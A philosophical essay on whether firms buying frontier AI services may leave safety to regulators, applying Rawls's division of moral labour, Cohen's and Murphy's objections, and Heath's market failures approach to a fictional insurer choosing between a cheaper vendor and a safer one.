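# Whether buyers of frontier AI may leave safety to regulators

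## What does it mean to leave AI safety to regulators?

In a division of moral labour, different agents have different moral tasks, so some may set aside aims that others are responsible for pursuing. *The division of moral labour and the basic structure restriction* (Porter, 2009) describes the version familiar from political philosophy, in which institutions rather than individuals pursue certain values, including justice. Two theories apply the idea to markets. John Rawls (1921–2002), an American political philosopher, held that a society's main institutions should keep it just while people and associations pursue their own ends within the rules. Joseph Heath, a Canadian philosopher, holds that firms may seek profit if they do not create or exploit market failures, and that the state should look after equality. Neither philosopher developed his theory with artificial intelligence in mind,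 so using the theories to judge AI purchases extends their views. This extension applies mainly to firms, which can buy AI on a larger scale than any household can.

Suppose an insurance company wants an AI service to read claims files, draft letters to policyholders and flag likely fraud. The service is worth $1.5m a year to the insurer. Vendor A charges $1.0m a year and vendor B charges $1.1m. Both products are legal and do the work equally well, but A has weaker safeguards. May the insurer simply choose A?

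The company and its prices are fictional. On these numbers, the insurer would gain $500,000 a year from A and $400,000 from B, so choosing B, the safer product, would cost it $100,000 a year, a fifth of its gain from A. It cannot claim that choosing B would put it out of business or leave it without the technology.

Both vendors sell access to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Safeguards are the measures a vendor takes to stop such a model from doing harm or helping someone else do it: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts for misuse, guarding the model against theft, and testing it before release. Some safeguards protect the customer. If a filter keeps policyholders' medical records from leaking, the insurer has its own reasons to pay for it, and the $1.5m already reflects them.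 Other safeguards protect strangers, such as a hospital that another customer of vendor A might attack with the model's help. Harm to these strangers is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of a transaction that falls on people outside it and is not included in the price.

Price-and-quality buying means choosing a product only by what it costs and how well it serves the buyer. Fink and Schubert's *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism* quotes the philosopher Waheed Hussain, who thinks that people who buy this way "can approach their choices as private purchasing decisions" and need not deliberate with their fellow citizens or give public reasons. "Quality" here covers only what affects the buyer. For an insurer buying AI, it includes a leak that would embarrass the insurer but not an attack on a hospital, unless the insurer covers that hospital.

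### The argument and its missing premise

An executive who wants to take A could defend the choice like this:

1. Protecting the public from dangerous AI is a public task.
2. Society has given that task to regulators.
3. The insurer obeys the law, and the law permits it to buy from A.
4. So the insurer may choose between A and B on price and quality alone.

The conclusion does not follow as it stands, because the move from the second step to the third needs a premise that people who argue this way seldom state: that regulators are doing their part. A day nurse may go home at the end of a shift because the night nurse has taken over the ward. If the night nurse has not turned up, her name on the rota does not mean the patients are being looked after, and most of us would think badly of a day nurse who pointed to it on her way out. Step 2 likewise establishes only that safety is the regulators'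 job, but the executive's conclusion depends on whether they are doing it.

The third step is similarly ambiguous, because the executive's "it's legal" can describe two situations. An authority may have examined products of this kind, set a limit on the danger they may pose and found this one within it. Or nobody may have written a rule that covers the product. The lack of a legal objection to vendor A is evidence of safety in the first case, because somebody competent has checked, but it is almost no evidence in the second.

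For the premise to be true, regulators must at least have rules that cover the relevant harm, a way to find out who breaks them, and penalties that make breaking them not worth the risk. The rules must also be strict enough that a decent buyer could ignore the remaining differences between lawful products. This last condition is difficult because people disagree about how strict the rules should be, and a buyer who must wait for perfect regulation before leaving safety to regulators will wait forever. The premise can therefore be more or less true, and a defender of the argument should explain how much regulation is enough.

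In *Consumption and Social Change*, Hassoun makes the condition part of her account of what consumers may do. She argues that under just institutions, people may generally consume as they like as long as they respect the institutions' rules. Without such institutions, "significant moral constraints on consumption exist", and people may not buy whatever they like if doing so relies on child labour, deepens poverty or destroys the environment. She is writing about shoppers, coffee and sweatshops, not AI. But if her account extends to the insurer, the executive must describe the institutions under which the insurer buys before reaching step 4.

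On her view, a lawful buying decision can be wrong even under good institutions. A white customer who refuses to buy from minority-owned businesses because he thinks white people should rule does wrong whether or not the law forbids it. A defender of the executive's argument can accept this, since the argument is only that regulators relieve buyers of one job, not of all moral obligations.

Fink and Schubert find a different gap. Hussain exempts price-and-quality buying from public duties because he thinks the market needs it to produce Pareto improvements, changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off. Fink and Schubert answer that particular purchases often fail to do this. The buyer may know too little and buy a defective car, or the purchase may benefit buyer and seller but harm the neighbours by polluting their drinking water. They conclude that Hussain's reasoning exempts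 only purchases that do contribute to such improvements, whatever the buyer intended. This seems right as far as it goes, and it shows why Hussain's argument needs the missing premise. If regulation has already forced polluters to stop or to pay, the price-and-quality buyer can go ahead without much thought for the neighbours. Otherwise, the price may be low partly because other people bear some of the cost.

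### Drivers and shoppers

The executive's argument is appealing largely because it resembles how people make everyday purchases. Most drivers choose a car by its price, size and running costs, and never study how engineers crash-test it. Someone buying chicken takes the cheaper pack without wondering which plant has the better hygiene record. We do not think these people are callous, because they assume, usually without putting it into words, that an unsafe car or a contaminated chicken would not have reached them.

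There is good evidence for the assumption in the case of cars. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new vehicles, and manufacturers must meet them and certify that they do. According to NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 through 2019, an average of over 16,000 a year. The agency was judging its own programme, and any such figure depends on a guess about how cars would have developed without the rules. But the technical report by Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) counts the costs of the standards as well as their benefits, and drivers' trust would still be reasonable even if the estimate of deaths prevented were much too high.

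The driver's attitude is reasonable because of several facts about car regulation, not because safety is someone else's job. The standard applies before the sale, so the maker has already certified every new car on the forecourt. One agency with engineers does work that millions of buyers would otherwise have to do themselves, badly and at great expense. Buyers can judge the results from a long record. Many of the standards also protect the buyer and the buyer's passengers, who would have reason to complain and to shop elsewhere if the protection failed. This last reason is even stronger for the shopper, since she will eat the chicken herself.

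Regulators have done less to protect people outside the car. Rules on brakes and lamps help pedestrians too, but NHTSA (2024) did not propose a standard requiring makers to design passenger vehicles to reduce head injuries to the pedestrians they strike until September 2024, fifty-six years after the first standard took effect. Two months later, NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) committed the agency to publishing which new vehicles meet a minimum threshold for protecting pedestrians, starting with the 2026 model year. A published rating doesn't compel manufacturers to meet that threshold. It works, if at all, through buyers who look it up and care about the result. So a driver who says that the regulator takes care of pedestrians is partly mistaken, because the regulator relies on buyers like her for some of that work.

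The insurer's position is more like hers with pedestrians than the shopper's with chicken. The two AI services are assumed to be equally good for the insurer and to differ only in the risk they pose to others, so nobody in the transaction has a selfish reason to care about that risk.

### Three questions

An executive who says that safety is the government's job and a critic who replies that the company is funding a careless vendor may both be right, because they are answering different questions. One question is what a buyer may do, such as whether the insurer may take A. Another is what a buyer must do about safety, both in this purchase and in general. A third is who should have the authority to set the safety standard that AI vendors must meet.

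If the insurer may take A, it has no duty to take B, but it may still have duties beyond the purchase. Somebody could think that the insurer may take A but must support a law that would force A to improve, or at least refrain from lobbying against one. Hassoun leaves room for this combination. In her account, consumers may buy much as they please under just institutions, but they often also have political obligations, which may include voting for suitable policies or engaging in advocacy.

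People most often confuse the question of authority with the others. Even if only a legislature, or an agency answerable to one, has the right to decide how safe an AI model must be, it does not follow that the insurer may choose A while the legislature deliberates. And even if the insurer has a duty to avoid A, it does not follow that it has standing to dictate terms to A or to the rest of the industry. Hussain draws a distinction that helps with this last point. His target is "social change ethical consumerism", in which a customer buys at least partly to give others an economic incentive to change their conduct. He thinks such customers take on duties rather like a legislator's. He sets aside the "clean hands" buyer, who only wants no part in a wrong. An insurer could sign the same contract with B for either reason, and on his view its duties to the public would depend on which reason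 it had.

### Households, firms and governments

The executive's argument is strongest for households. A family with an AI subscription spends its own money, has no practical way to inspect a vendor's safeguards, and would be worse off if it had to research how every purchase affects the public good.

A firm has no private life to protect in that sense. Its managers spend other people's money, which gives them a reason to be careful with the extra $100,000, but its lawyers and purchasing staff can ask a vendor for test results and read them. Heath's theory began as an account of what professional managers owe. As Mejia and Mass observe in discussing his later book *Ethics for Capitalists*, he has since widened it to guide any economic actor in a capitalist system. The theory therefore clearly covers the insurer when it buys AI, as well as when it sells policies.

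Public bodies, like firms, count as enterprise buyers when they buy AI services for their own operations. But a national government that buys AI for its tax office cannot plausibly say that it leaves safety to the regulators, since it appoints them and proposes the laws they enforce. A town council or a public hospital can say so more plausibly because it has no power to regulate AI. Its position is roughly the same as the insurer's, though it spends taxpayers' money. However, when a large public purchaser writes safety terms into its contracts, it may in effect be making rules for the whole industry without a vote in any legislature, which again raises the question of authority.

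### Who defends the division and who limits it

Rawls defends the division for people living under just institutions. Thomas Nagel defends it too, though Hassoun reports that Nagel worries people living under such institutions might lose the motivation to adhere to them. In a symposium with Munoz-Dardé, Samuel Scheffler supports it as a strategy for accommodating diverse values and denies that it is "an apology for economic self-interest". Heath defends a division between market and state, and Hussain specifically defends the privacy of buying on price and quality.

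G. A. Cohen, by contrast, attacked Rawls's restriction of principles of justice to institutions, which the division seems made to support. Abraham Singer, in *Justice Failure* (2018), starts from Heath's approach and argues that managers also have obligations where the state has failed to secure equality. Porter finds the division attractive as a general proposal, but he examines five ways of using it to defend Rawls against Cohen and rejects them all.

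## Why did Rawls leave people free to pursue their own ends?

In his main book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls applies principles of justice first to a society's institutions. He later conceded that the book had not explained this choice well enough, and he tried to explain it in *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978). By the basic structure he means the way a society's main institutions fit together into one system, give people rights and duties, and affect how they divide the gains from working together. It includes the constitution, property law, the family and the organisation of the economy.

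Rawls has two principles for this structure. One guarantees everyone the same basic liberties. The other requires fair equality of opportunity and allows economic inequalities only where they bring the greatest benefit to the worst off. This limit on inequalities is called the difference principle, and most disputes about Rawls's division of labour concern it. A legislature designing a tax system should ask how the worst off will fare under it, but a plumber setting his prices need not. Plumbers' prices affect the poor too, so Rawls needed a reason to treat the two differently.

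### Fair bargains with an unfair result

Rawls begins with a view he finds in John Locke and in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On this view, if people start with just holdings and every later exchange is fair, the resulting distribution is also just. Rawls objects that exchanges that each look fair can together destroy the conditions that made them fair.

Suppose two families each have $100,000. One owns a shop on a street that happens to become busy, and its wealth grows by 5% a year after living costs, while the other family's grows by 2%. After sixty years the first family has about $1.87m and the second about $330,000. Nobody stole or lied, and both sets of parents left their money to their children. But the shopkeeper's grandchildren can afford better schools and large political donations, while the other grandchildren may have to take whatever job they can find.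 If gaps like this become common in a society, people no longer have equal opportunities or equal political influence, and the poorer party to a bargain may be unable to refuse it.

It is hard to say who should have behaved differently. The shopkeeper could not have foreseen what the street would become. If she had decided to give away some of her profit, she would not have known how much to give or to whom, and her restraint would have done nothing about thousands of other families. Rawls stresses that the combined result of many transactions depends on accidents and unforeseeable consequences. He also wants the rules for individuals to be clear and simple, and a rule to trade only in ways that keep wealth evenly spread for three generations would not be clear or simple.

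So he leaves the correction to institutions: inheritance law, taxes and public education. He compares their work to the draft in professional basketball, where the champions choose new players last. The draft keeps the teams evenly matched from year to year, so no player has to miss a shot on purpose to keep them even. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* similarly says that a society should make sure the rules of the game are fair, and people can then play freely.

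Rawls divides the rules into those that preserve background justice, meaning the conditions under which bargains are fair, and those that govern the bargains directly, such as the law of contract. He thinks serious defects in either set can ruin the whole arrangement.

### What the freedom depends on

Rawls concludes that individuals and associations are free to advance their permissible ends, "secure in the knowledge that elsewhere in the social system" the regulations that preserve background justice "are in force" (quoted in Cheng 2020, a doctoral thesis on Cohen's challenge to Rawls). He counts firms among the associations, so his conclusion covers the insurer choosing between vendors A and B.

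People can know only what is true, so if the regulations are not in force, the insurer cannot be secure in the knowledge that they are. It may sincerely believe that they are, and we might then excuse its mistake. The regulations in force must also be the ones that background justice needs.

Rawls says people are free to pursue their own ends when the institutions are in place. As a defender of the insurer could point out, it does not follow that they are unfree otherwise. But Rawls excuses the shopkeeper from tracking the long-run effects of her sales because somebody else deals with them. Where nobody does, that reason no longer applies, and anyone who wants to keep the freedom needs another argument. There may be one, for example that a lone shopkeeper can achieve nothing.

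*The Basic Structure as Subject* assumes a well-ordered society, in which everyone complies with just institutions and fulfils their duties. Rawls later wrote that how far his principle of distribution holds outside a setting of just institutions was a separate question that he would not consider. People who quote him to defend business as usual in a badly governed market are therefore relying on a theory that assumes good governance, and Rawls did not settle whether it applies to their case.

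### Other reasons for dividing the work

Another reason for the division is that a tax office can work out what the worst off are owed once for everybody. If every citizen had to work this out and then pay a share, most would spend a great deal of time on it and get it wrong.

Another reason is coordination. A shopkeeper who pays for her employees' children to attend a good school has to raise her prices, and may lose customers to a rival who pays nothing. A tax that both shops must pay puts neither at a disadvantage. People who would gladly contribute if others did can then contribute without fear of being the only ones.

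In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), Thomas Nagel adds a reason that has more to do with how people live. He describes a conflict each person faces between two standpoints. From the personal one, I care most about my own projects, family and friends. From the impersonal one, I can see that nobody's life matters more than anyone else's, and this seems to demand far more from me than I am willing to give. Nagel hopes institutions can take over much of what the impersonal standpoint demands, so that people can favour their own children without feeling that they have abandoned everybody else's.

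Scheffler also starts from a conflict, but one among our values. As Cheng explains his view, many of our ordinary norms hold us responsible only to people we have some relationship with and only for the effects of our own actions. In Scheffler's words, "the world of individual responsibility is much smaller than the world as a whole". Justice and equality apply much more widely. Scheffler thinks that neither group of values derives from the other, and that a decent society must make room for both by assigning them to different agents. He reads Rawls's argument about background justice as secondary to the idea that different values matter most in different contexts.

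These last two arguments hardly apply to the insurer. It has no children to favour and no friendships that a safety review would spoil. Its managers have both, but choosing B would take them perhaps a few afternoons of reading, and the company would pay the $100,000 a year. The arguments from cost and coordination apply fully to firms, but they are arguments for having an inspector. Without one, firms save money only because nobody does the inspecting.

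### Cohen and Murphy

G. A. Cohen (1941–2009), a Canadian-born philosopher who taught at Oxford, argued in "Where the Action Is" (1997) and elsewhere that Rawls asked too little of individuals. Suppose a surgeon would work full-time for $200,000 a year but tells her hospital she will drop to three days a week unless it pays her $350,000. The hospital pays because its patients, including the poorest, need her. On Rawls's theory, the resulting inequality may well be just, since the worst off would do worse without it.

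Cohen replies that the extra $150,000 is necessary only because the surgeon has made it necessary. If she sincerely believes that inequalities must benefit the worst off, she can hardly use her own unwillingness to work without the extra money as proof that this inequality benefits them. Cheng reports that Cohen finds it "absurd" to leave egalitarian justice to institutions alone. He thinks a just society would also need an egalitarian ethos, a shared attitude that leads talented people not to bargain for all they can get.

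Cohen also objects to Rawls's account of the basic structure. Rawls says justice applies to this structure because it affects people's lives so deeply, and he counts the family as part of it. But which parent gives up a career to look after the children depends largely on custom rather than law, and custom consists of what people habitually choose to do. If Rawls leaves custom out of the basic structure, he ignores something that affects lives as deeply as many laws do. If he includes it, his principles already apply to personal conduct, and he can no longer maintain the division between institutions and individuals.

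Hodgson (2012), in *Why the Basic Structure?*, suggests in Rawls's defence that the basic structure is special because it controls how people can form and pursue an idea of a good life, which is more than having a large effect on their prospects. Living under it is like being born in the middle of a game that one cannot leave and whose rules cover nearly everything. He thinks a sexist ethos can also control people in this way, so justice applies to it as well. A surgeon's hard bargaining does not control people in this way, at least in a society whose institutions satisfy the difference principle. It would be more likely to in a sufficiently unjust society, because people at the bottom would be so vulnerable. Hodgson's defence of the surgeon's freedom therefore depends on the institutions being just, as Rawls's own argument does.

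Liam Murphy, a legal philosopher at New York University, rejects the division more fundamentally. Rawls expects different first principles for the state, for associations and for persons. In *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, Murphy (1998) argues that all the fundamental principles for designing institutions also apply to people's conduct. He does not object to relying mainly on institutions to achieve justice, since they reduce the burden on each person. But in his view this is only a reason to use institutions as a tool, and people should check whether the tool works.

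Suppose a woman in a country with unjust taxes has $1,000 to spare. If she gives it to a campaign for tax reform, she raises the chance of a law worth $200m to the poor by one in a million, so her gift is worth $200 to them on average. If she gives it directly to a poor family, they receive the whole $1,000. Murphy would tell her to give it to the family, because he thinks she should promote justice by the most effective means she has, and she has no special duty to work through institutions. He thinks trying only to reform bad institutions is often a poor way to help.

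A Rawlsian can reply that Murphy misunderstands the purpose of the principles. *Institutions and Social Justice* (2004), a University of Pennsylvania doctoral dissertation, argues that he and Cohen both misconstrue how principles for institutions and principles for individuals work together. On this view, a society chooses its ground rules because they can produce the results that the principles describe. Its members must mostly comply with just rules and support them, but are not themselves responsible for producing those results. Similarly, a referee should treat both teams alike, but it is not a striker's role to pass to the losing side out of fairness.

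This reply shows that a person can care about justice without trying to bring about a just distribution in every transaction. It is convincing when institutions are working but less convincing when they fail, and there Murphy's view has an advantage because it needs no new principle. On Murphy's view, a buyer of AI always has a reason to care about the people a product may harm. A good regulator deals with most of the danger and leaves the buyer little to do, but she still has that reason and must act on it if the regulator fails. Rawls's division gives her more freedom than this when institutions are working.

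Scheffler's appeal to different values does not decide between Rawls and Cohen. Cheng observes that Cohen called himself a "radical pluralist" and agreed that there are many basic values and no principled way to resolve conflicts among them. One can believe this and still think that a surgeon should consider how her salary affects the poor.

### From fair shares to safety

Even if Rawls is right here and the surgeon may bargain as she likes, it doesn't follow that the insurer may ignore safety. The surgeon's case is about how a society divides what it produces, while the insurer's is about people getting hurt, and Rawls never applied his theory to that case.

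The two problems differ in whether we can judge an outcome by itself. Rawls thinks we cannot tell whether a surgeon's salary of $350,000 is fair from the amount alone. We also have to know the rules under which she earned it, what tax she pays and whether other people had a fair chance at her job. We need no such information to see that something has gone wrong when an attack shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies.

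Distribution and safety also differ in how well institutions can repair a mistake. If the market pays a surgeon too much this year, a tax can take some of it back next year and spend it on the poor. If unsafe surgery kills a patient, a court can order compensation for the family but cannot undo the death. Rawls could let people pursue their own ends because taxes could correct the distribution later. Safety rules have to work before the harm happens, so a buyer of frontier AI has less reason to rely on a regulator who expects to catch up in a few years.

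Still, part of Rawls's argument carries over well. One insurer's contract will hardly affect vendor A's behaviour. But if hundreds of insurers, banks and law firms choose A because it is cheaper, they may together make weak safeguards the more profitable strategy, although none of them intended this and none could have prevented it alone. This is much like the shopkeeper's problem, and a rule that applies to every vendor is again the sensible remedy. Rawls even provides some basis for treating such a rule as a matter of justice, because his basic liberties include the physical integrity of the person, and the principle that protects them has priority over the difference principle. Not every risk of an accident violates a basic liberty, but a state that left people open to serious attacks could not justify doing so by distributing income fairly.

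Rawls also thinks people have moral duties that the division of labour was never meant to remove. *A Theory of Justice* calls them natural duties, because people have them regardless of what they have promised or which institutions they live under. One is the duty of mutual aid, which requires us to help people in need or danger when we can do so without excessive risk or loss. We also have duties not to harm or injure others, not to cause unnecessary suffering, and to show one another respect. Finally, the duty of justice requires us to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to us, and to help establish just arrangements that do not yet exist, at least when this places little burden on us.

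Rawls addresses these duties to persons. Whether a company can also have them matters little for the insurer, because the managers who sign its contracts are persons. The duties explain why Rawls left people free to pursue only their *permissible* ends. The economist John Harsanyi had criticised the difference principle as a basis for morality, and Rawls replied in *The Basic Structure as Subject* that he had never proposed it as one. It was one principle among others, and it applied to the basic structure. The surgeon may be free to ignore the difference principle when she negotiates her salary, but she still may not operate drunk. For the same reason, the insurer cannot use Rawls's division to excuse an injury, even if its regulators are excellent.

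### Does buying a risky product injure anyone?

The duty not to injure would settle the insurer's choice if buying from A counted as injuring people. Some buyers do injure people with what they buy. If the insurer knew that A's product wrongly flagged honest policyholders as frauds and still used it to refuse their claims, the insurer would be harming them, even though A made the tool. But in the insurer's actual choice, A and B differ only in what their other customers might do.

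A shop that hires a cheap delivery company, knowing that the company's lorries have bad brakes, itself increases the danger to pedestrians, because every order puts a dangerous lorry on the road. By contrast, the insurer's use of A for its claims files does not make it easier for a criminal elsewhere to attack a hospital. If the insurer contributes to that attack, it does so by paying A, and the attack still depends on A's decision to spend little on safeguards and the criminal's decision to use the model. We would not ordinarily say that such a distant customer had injured the patient. She might still be complicit, and more clearly so if she knew that criminals were already using A's model and that A was doing nothing about it.

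A drunk driver who gets home safely has still acted wrongly, so a sensible duty not to injure must cover carelessness as well as actual harm. As Hodgson explains it, Rawls divided responsibility between society, which must provide people with basic liberties, fair opportunities and a fair share of resources, and individuals, who must adjust their aims to what they can expect to have. Arthur Ripstein, a legal philosopher at Toronto, connected this division in 2004 with tort law, the law that makes people pay for certain injuries they cause. A person who pursues her own aims but leaves strangers to bear the consequences of her carelessness has not met her responsibility under this division.

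Learned Hand, an American judge, proposed a formula in 1947 that can be used to decide how much care a buyer owes. Under it, a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss the accident would cause. For the insurer, the precaution is choosing B, which costs $100,000 a year. Suppose that A has revenue of $2bn a year, of which the insurer supplies $1m, or 0.05%, and that A's weak safeguards cause expected losses of $50m a year. If we blame customers in proportion to what they pay, the insurer's share is $25,000, so the formula does not require it to choose B. If the expected losses are $500m, the insurer's share rises to $250,000, and it would be careless not to choose B.

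These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones with much confidence. Dividing the blame by revenue is also disputable, since losing one contract might change nothing at A or might persuade it to improve. Rawls would have objected more deeply to treating the sum as the whole answer, because he opposed adding up gains and losses across different people as if they belonged to one person. But the calculation shows why calling a purchase an injury settles so little. The shop that knowingly uses lorries with bad brakes clearly injures others, but whether the insurer does depends on how dangerous A is and how much of that danger we attribute to its customers.

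Courts and regulators usually decide what counts as reasonable care, so a buyer who wants to know whether she is being careless will often look to institutions that may be missing. She still has some standard without them, since people could see that it was wrong to drive a cart they could not stop before anyone had written rules about brakes. But this kind of wrong is easiest to see in extreme cases, and vendor A may not be an extreme case.

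The duty of mutual aid does not clearly settle the question either. Its clearest cases involve an identifiable person in danger and somebody nearby who can help, whereas the insurer would be paying to reduce a small risk to people it will never meet. The duty of justice applies more directly, because it does not require the insurer to have caused anything. If the institutions that should protect those people do not exist, the insurer's managers have a duty to help create them when the burden on themselves is small, though it is much harder to say what they must do when other firms do nothing. They could fulfil some of that duty by supporting a law on AI safeguards, whichever vendor they choose.

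## What does the market failures approach ask of firms that buy AI?

Rawls gives the insurer's managers a reason to support a law on AI safeguards, but he leaves open which vendor they may choose in the meantime. Joseph Heath's market failures approach applies more directly to that choice, because it is a theory of how firms may make money. Heath set it out in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) and revised it in *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023). His central idea is that society lets firms seek profit because their competition usually benefits people, so firms may not seek profit in ways that defeat this purpose.

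### Why society lets firms seek profit

Heath starts from the idea that people who work together produce more than they could alone. They all have an interest in making the total as large as possible, but each also wants a bigger share of it. Blunden (2021), in *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures*, explains that Heath draws two principles from this, efficiency to serve the common interest and equality to address the conflict over shares. Heath means Pareto efficiency, which is achieved when no change could benefit one person without harming another. Endörfer and Larue (2024), in *What’s the Point of Efficiency?*, report that he finds efficiency less controversial than equality, because redistribution creates losers while an efficiency gain need not.

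Suppose an AI vendor can serve a small clinic for $60,000 a year, and the clinic would pay up to $80,000. If they agree on $70,000, each gains $10,000. But if the vendor has no rivals and charges every customer $100,000, the clinic doesn't buy, and nobody gets the $20,000 of possible benefit. Economists call this lost benefit a deadweight loss. A rival with the same costs would offer the clinic a lower price, and such competition pushes prices down towards the level at which supply meets demand.

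Competitive prices also reflect what society gives up to provide an AI service, namely the other things that the same engineers, chips and electricity could have produced. A buyer who compares her own benefit with the price is therefore comparing it with what everyone else gives up, whether or not she cares about them. This is perhaps the best argument for buying on price and quality.

Economists have proved the general idea in the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, which states that a perfectly competitive market reaches a Pareto-efficient result when everyone in it pursues their own interests. This holds only if buyers and sellers have the same information about the product, no firm is large enough to influence the price, and new firms can enter freely. There must also be no transaction costs, economies of scale or externalities. No real market meets all these conditions. A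 market failure occurs when a market falls short of them and produces an inefficient result.

Competition also requires behaviour that would be odd elsewhere. Two shopkeepers who agreed to stop undercutting each other would seem friendly, but managers can go to prison for agreeing on prices, as Rauterberg points out in *The Corporation's Place in Society*. Heath describes the market as a "staged competition", which society sets up for its results. The competitors need not aim for those results, just as a defence lawyer can serve justice by arguing only for her client.

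### Ten duties

This defence of profit also limits how firms may pursue it. If a steel mill undercuts its rivals by letting its smoke drift over a town instead of filtering it, the mill profits by harming the townspeople, and the reason for letting firms make money doesn't apply. Heath concludes that a firm may use only the strategies that would be available under perfect competition, such as making a better product or making the same one more cheaply. Where the law leaves a gap, he thinks firms should respect the spirit of the rules.

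In the 2014 book he gives ten examples of what this involves. In slightly different words, a firm should:

1. keep its negative externalities to a minimum;
2. compete only on price and quality;
3. narrow the gap between what it knows and what its customers know;
4. not take advantage of having many scattered owners who can't easily supervise it;
5. not put up barriers that keep new firms out of the market;
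6. not use profits from one product to subsidise another until its rivals give up;
7. not oppose regulation that aims to correct market imperfections;
8. not seek tariffs or other protection;
9. treat prices as something the market decides;
10. not behave opportunistically towards customers or other firms.

Most of these duties concern firms as sellers. Even the duty to compete only on price and quality governs how a firm may win customers, so it doesn't permit a firm to ignore everything else when it buys. But several other duties can apply to an AI purchase. A bank should not sign an exclusive contract with the best vendor merely to keep the technology from smaller banks. Nor should it let a vendor spend a year adapting a model to the bank's records and then threaten to leave unless the price falls by half.

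Externalities matter most for the choice between A and B. Economists distinguish harm that reaches outsiders directly, like smoke or a cyberattack, from losses that reach them through prices. If the insurer chooses B, vendor A loses a contract. If the insurer's new software drafts letters so well that demand for clerks' work falls, twenty clerks lose their jobs. Neither loss is a market failure, so Heath's duty does not cover it, though Endörfer and Larue object that such losses can be severe. The duty does cover the attack on a hospital, because that harm is direct.

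The duty about information falls first on the vendors, who know far more about their safeguards than the insurer does. It would require A to tell customers what its tests found even if no law required it. The philosopher Christopher McMahon proposed a very similar theory in 1981, and in his version sellers must also correct their customers' mistaken beliefs about the product. Moriarty (2019), in *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach*, shows how demanding such duties are with the example of a hedge fund manager, who would have to tell buyers everything she knew about a company's finances before selling them its shares.

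Sometimes the buyer knows more than the seller. Suppose the insurer's security staff are testing A and discover a phrase that switches off its filters. Heath's 2014 duty concerns only what a firm's customers don't know, but Mejia and Mass report that the 2023 version forbids market actors in general from creating or exploiting gaps in information. Under that version, the insurer could hardly keep the flaw secret to gain an advantage in negotiating next year's contract. The insurer also has customers, who can't know when they choose a policy how often its software will mistake an honest claim for fraud.

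The duty not to oppose corrective regulation may cost AI buyers more than the other duties, because they are likely to pay part of the cost of any rule that makes vendors spend more on safeguards. Suppose a bill would require vendors to monitor accounts for misuse and would raise AI prices by 3%. If the insurer's trade association asked for money to campaign against the bill, the insurer should refuse under Heath's duty. It would not have to campaign for the bill, so on this point the duty is weaker than Rawls's duty to help establish just arrangements.

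A bill that aims to correct a market failure can still be a bad one. If it would cost vendors and regulators $400m a year to prevent $100m of harm, it is hard to believe that Heath wants firms to keep quiet about the figures. But a firm that expects to pay for a rule is a poor judge of whether the rule is worth its cost, and the duty would have no force if every firm could escape it with a pessimistic forecast. Blunden adds that much corporate lobbying seeks subsidies or policies that help the lobbyist and harm its competitors, which already breaks the duty to compete only on price and quality. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* proposes amending Heath's theory on the ground that such rent-seeking is a failure of government rather than of the market.

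### What Heath leaves to the state

Heath leaves equality to the state, but not every consequence of firms' pursuit of profit. If firms set their prices to help the poor, the prices will no longer reflect what things cost to produce, and people will make worse decisions about what to buy. On Blunden's reading, Heath thinks governments can usually achieve the same equality more efficiently through taxes. A value-added tax distorts choices less than fixed prices do, and a carbon tax can correct a market failure while raising money to redistribute. So when the insurer chooses a vendor, it may ignore that A pays its office cleaners less than B does, provided both pay the going rate. Singer disputes this for societies where the state has failed to secure equality.

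Safety is a matter of efficiency, because an attack on a hospital is an externality. Heath also makes the state responsible for correcting externalities, but only where a rule would save more than it costs to administer. Suppose a hundred firms each cause outsiders $100,000 of harm a year, and each could prevent it for $20,000. Prevention would save a net $8m. If inspecting the firms would cost $9m, a sensible government will not pass a law. Under Heath's approach, each firm should still spend $20,000 to spare other people $100,000 of harm.

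Other duties are hard to write into law. Moriarty gives the example of a ban on marketing to children, which a legislature might be unable to draft or enforce, and quotes Heath's description of the law as "a somewhat blunt instrument". Cohen and Peterson (2019), in *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath’s Market Failures Approach*, therefore describe Heath's business ethics as a combination of regulation and "beyond-compliance norms", moral duties that go further than the law. Rauterberg calls it an illusion that managers have no obligation to do the right thing when the government fails to correct a market failure, partly because democracies often fail to pass even laws that would plainly help.

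So Heath never claimed that firms could leave all safety to regulators. His theory doesn't fully support the executive's argument, since "it's legal" does not show that the insurer is respecting the purpose of the market. But according to Mejia and Mass, Heath thinks that following the rules is generally enough when a market is working as designed, with effective competition law and environmental law. The better the law deals with dangerous AI, the less a firm has to do beyond obeying it.

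### The insurer's choice with the harm included

Suppose that a contract with A adds $0.30m a year to the expected harm to outsiders, and a contract with B adds $0.05m. The $0.30m might represent one chance in a thousand of an attack that costs $300m. Suppose also that each vendor's price equals its cost of production. All these figures are invented.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the insurer | $1.50m | $1.50m |
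| Price, equal to production cost | $1.00m | $1.10m |
| Insurer's gain | $0.50m | $0.40m |
| Expected harm to outsiders | $0.30m | $0.05m |
| Gain to society | $0.20m | $0.35m |

If the insurer chooses A over B, it gains an extra $100,000 but outsiders lose an extra $250,000, so society is $150,000 worse off. Suppose the government charges each vendor for the expected harm from its contract, and the vendors pass the whole charge on to the insurer. A would then cost $1.30m and B would cost $1.15m. The insurer would gain $0.20m from A and $0.35m from B, so it would choose B without having to consider the hospital.

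The result depends on how much danger the insurer's contract adds. A steel mill makes more smoke with every tonne it sells, but the danger from an AI vendor comes largely from its other customers. The insurer's contract might still add to that danger indirectly, for instance by funding a careless vendor's growth. If the contract adds no danger with either vendor, A is better for society by $100,000, however dangerous A is.

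### Does the buyer exploit anything?

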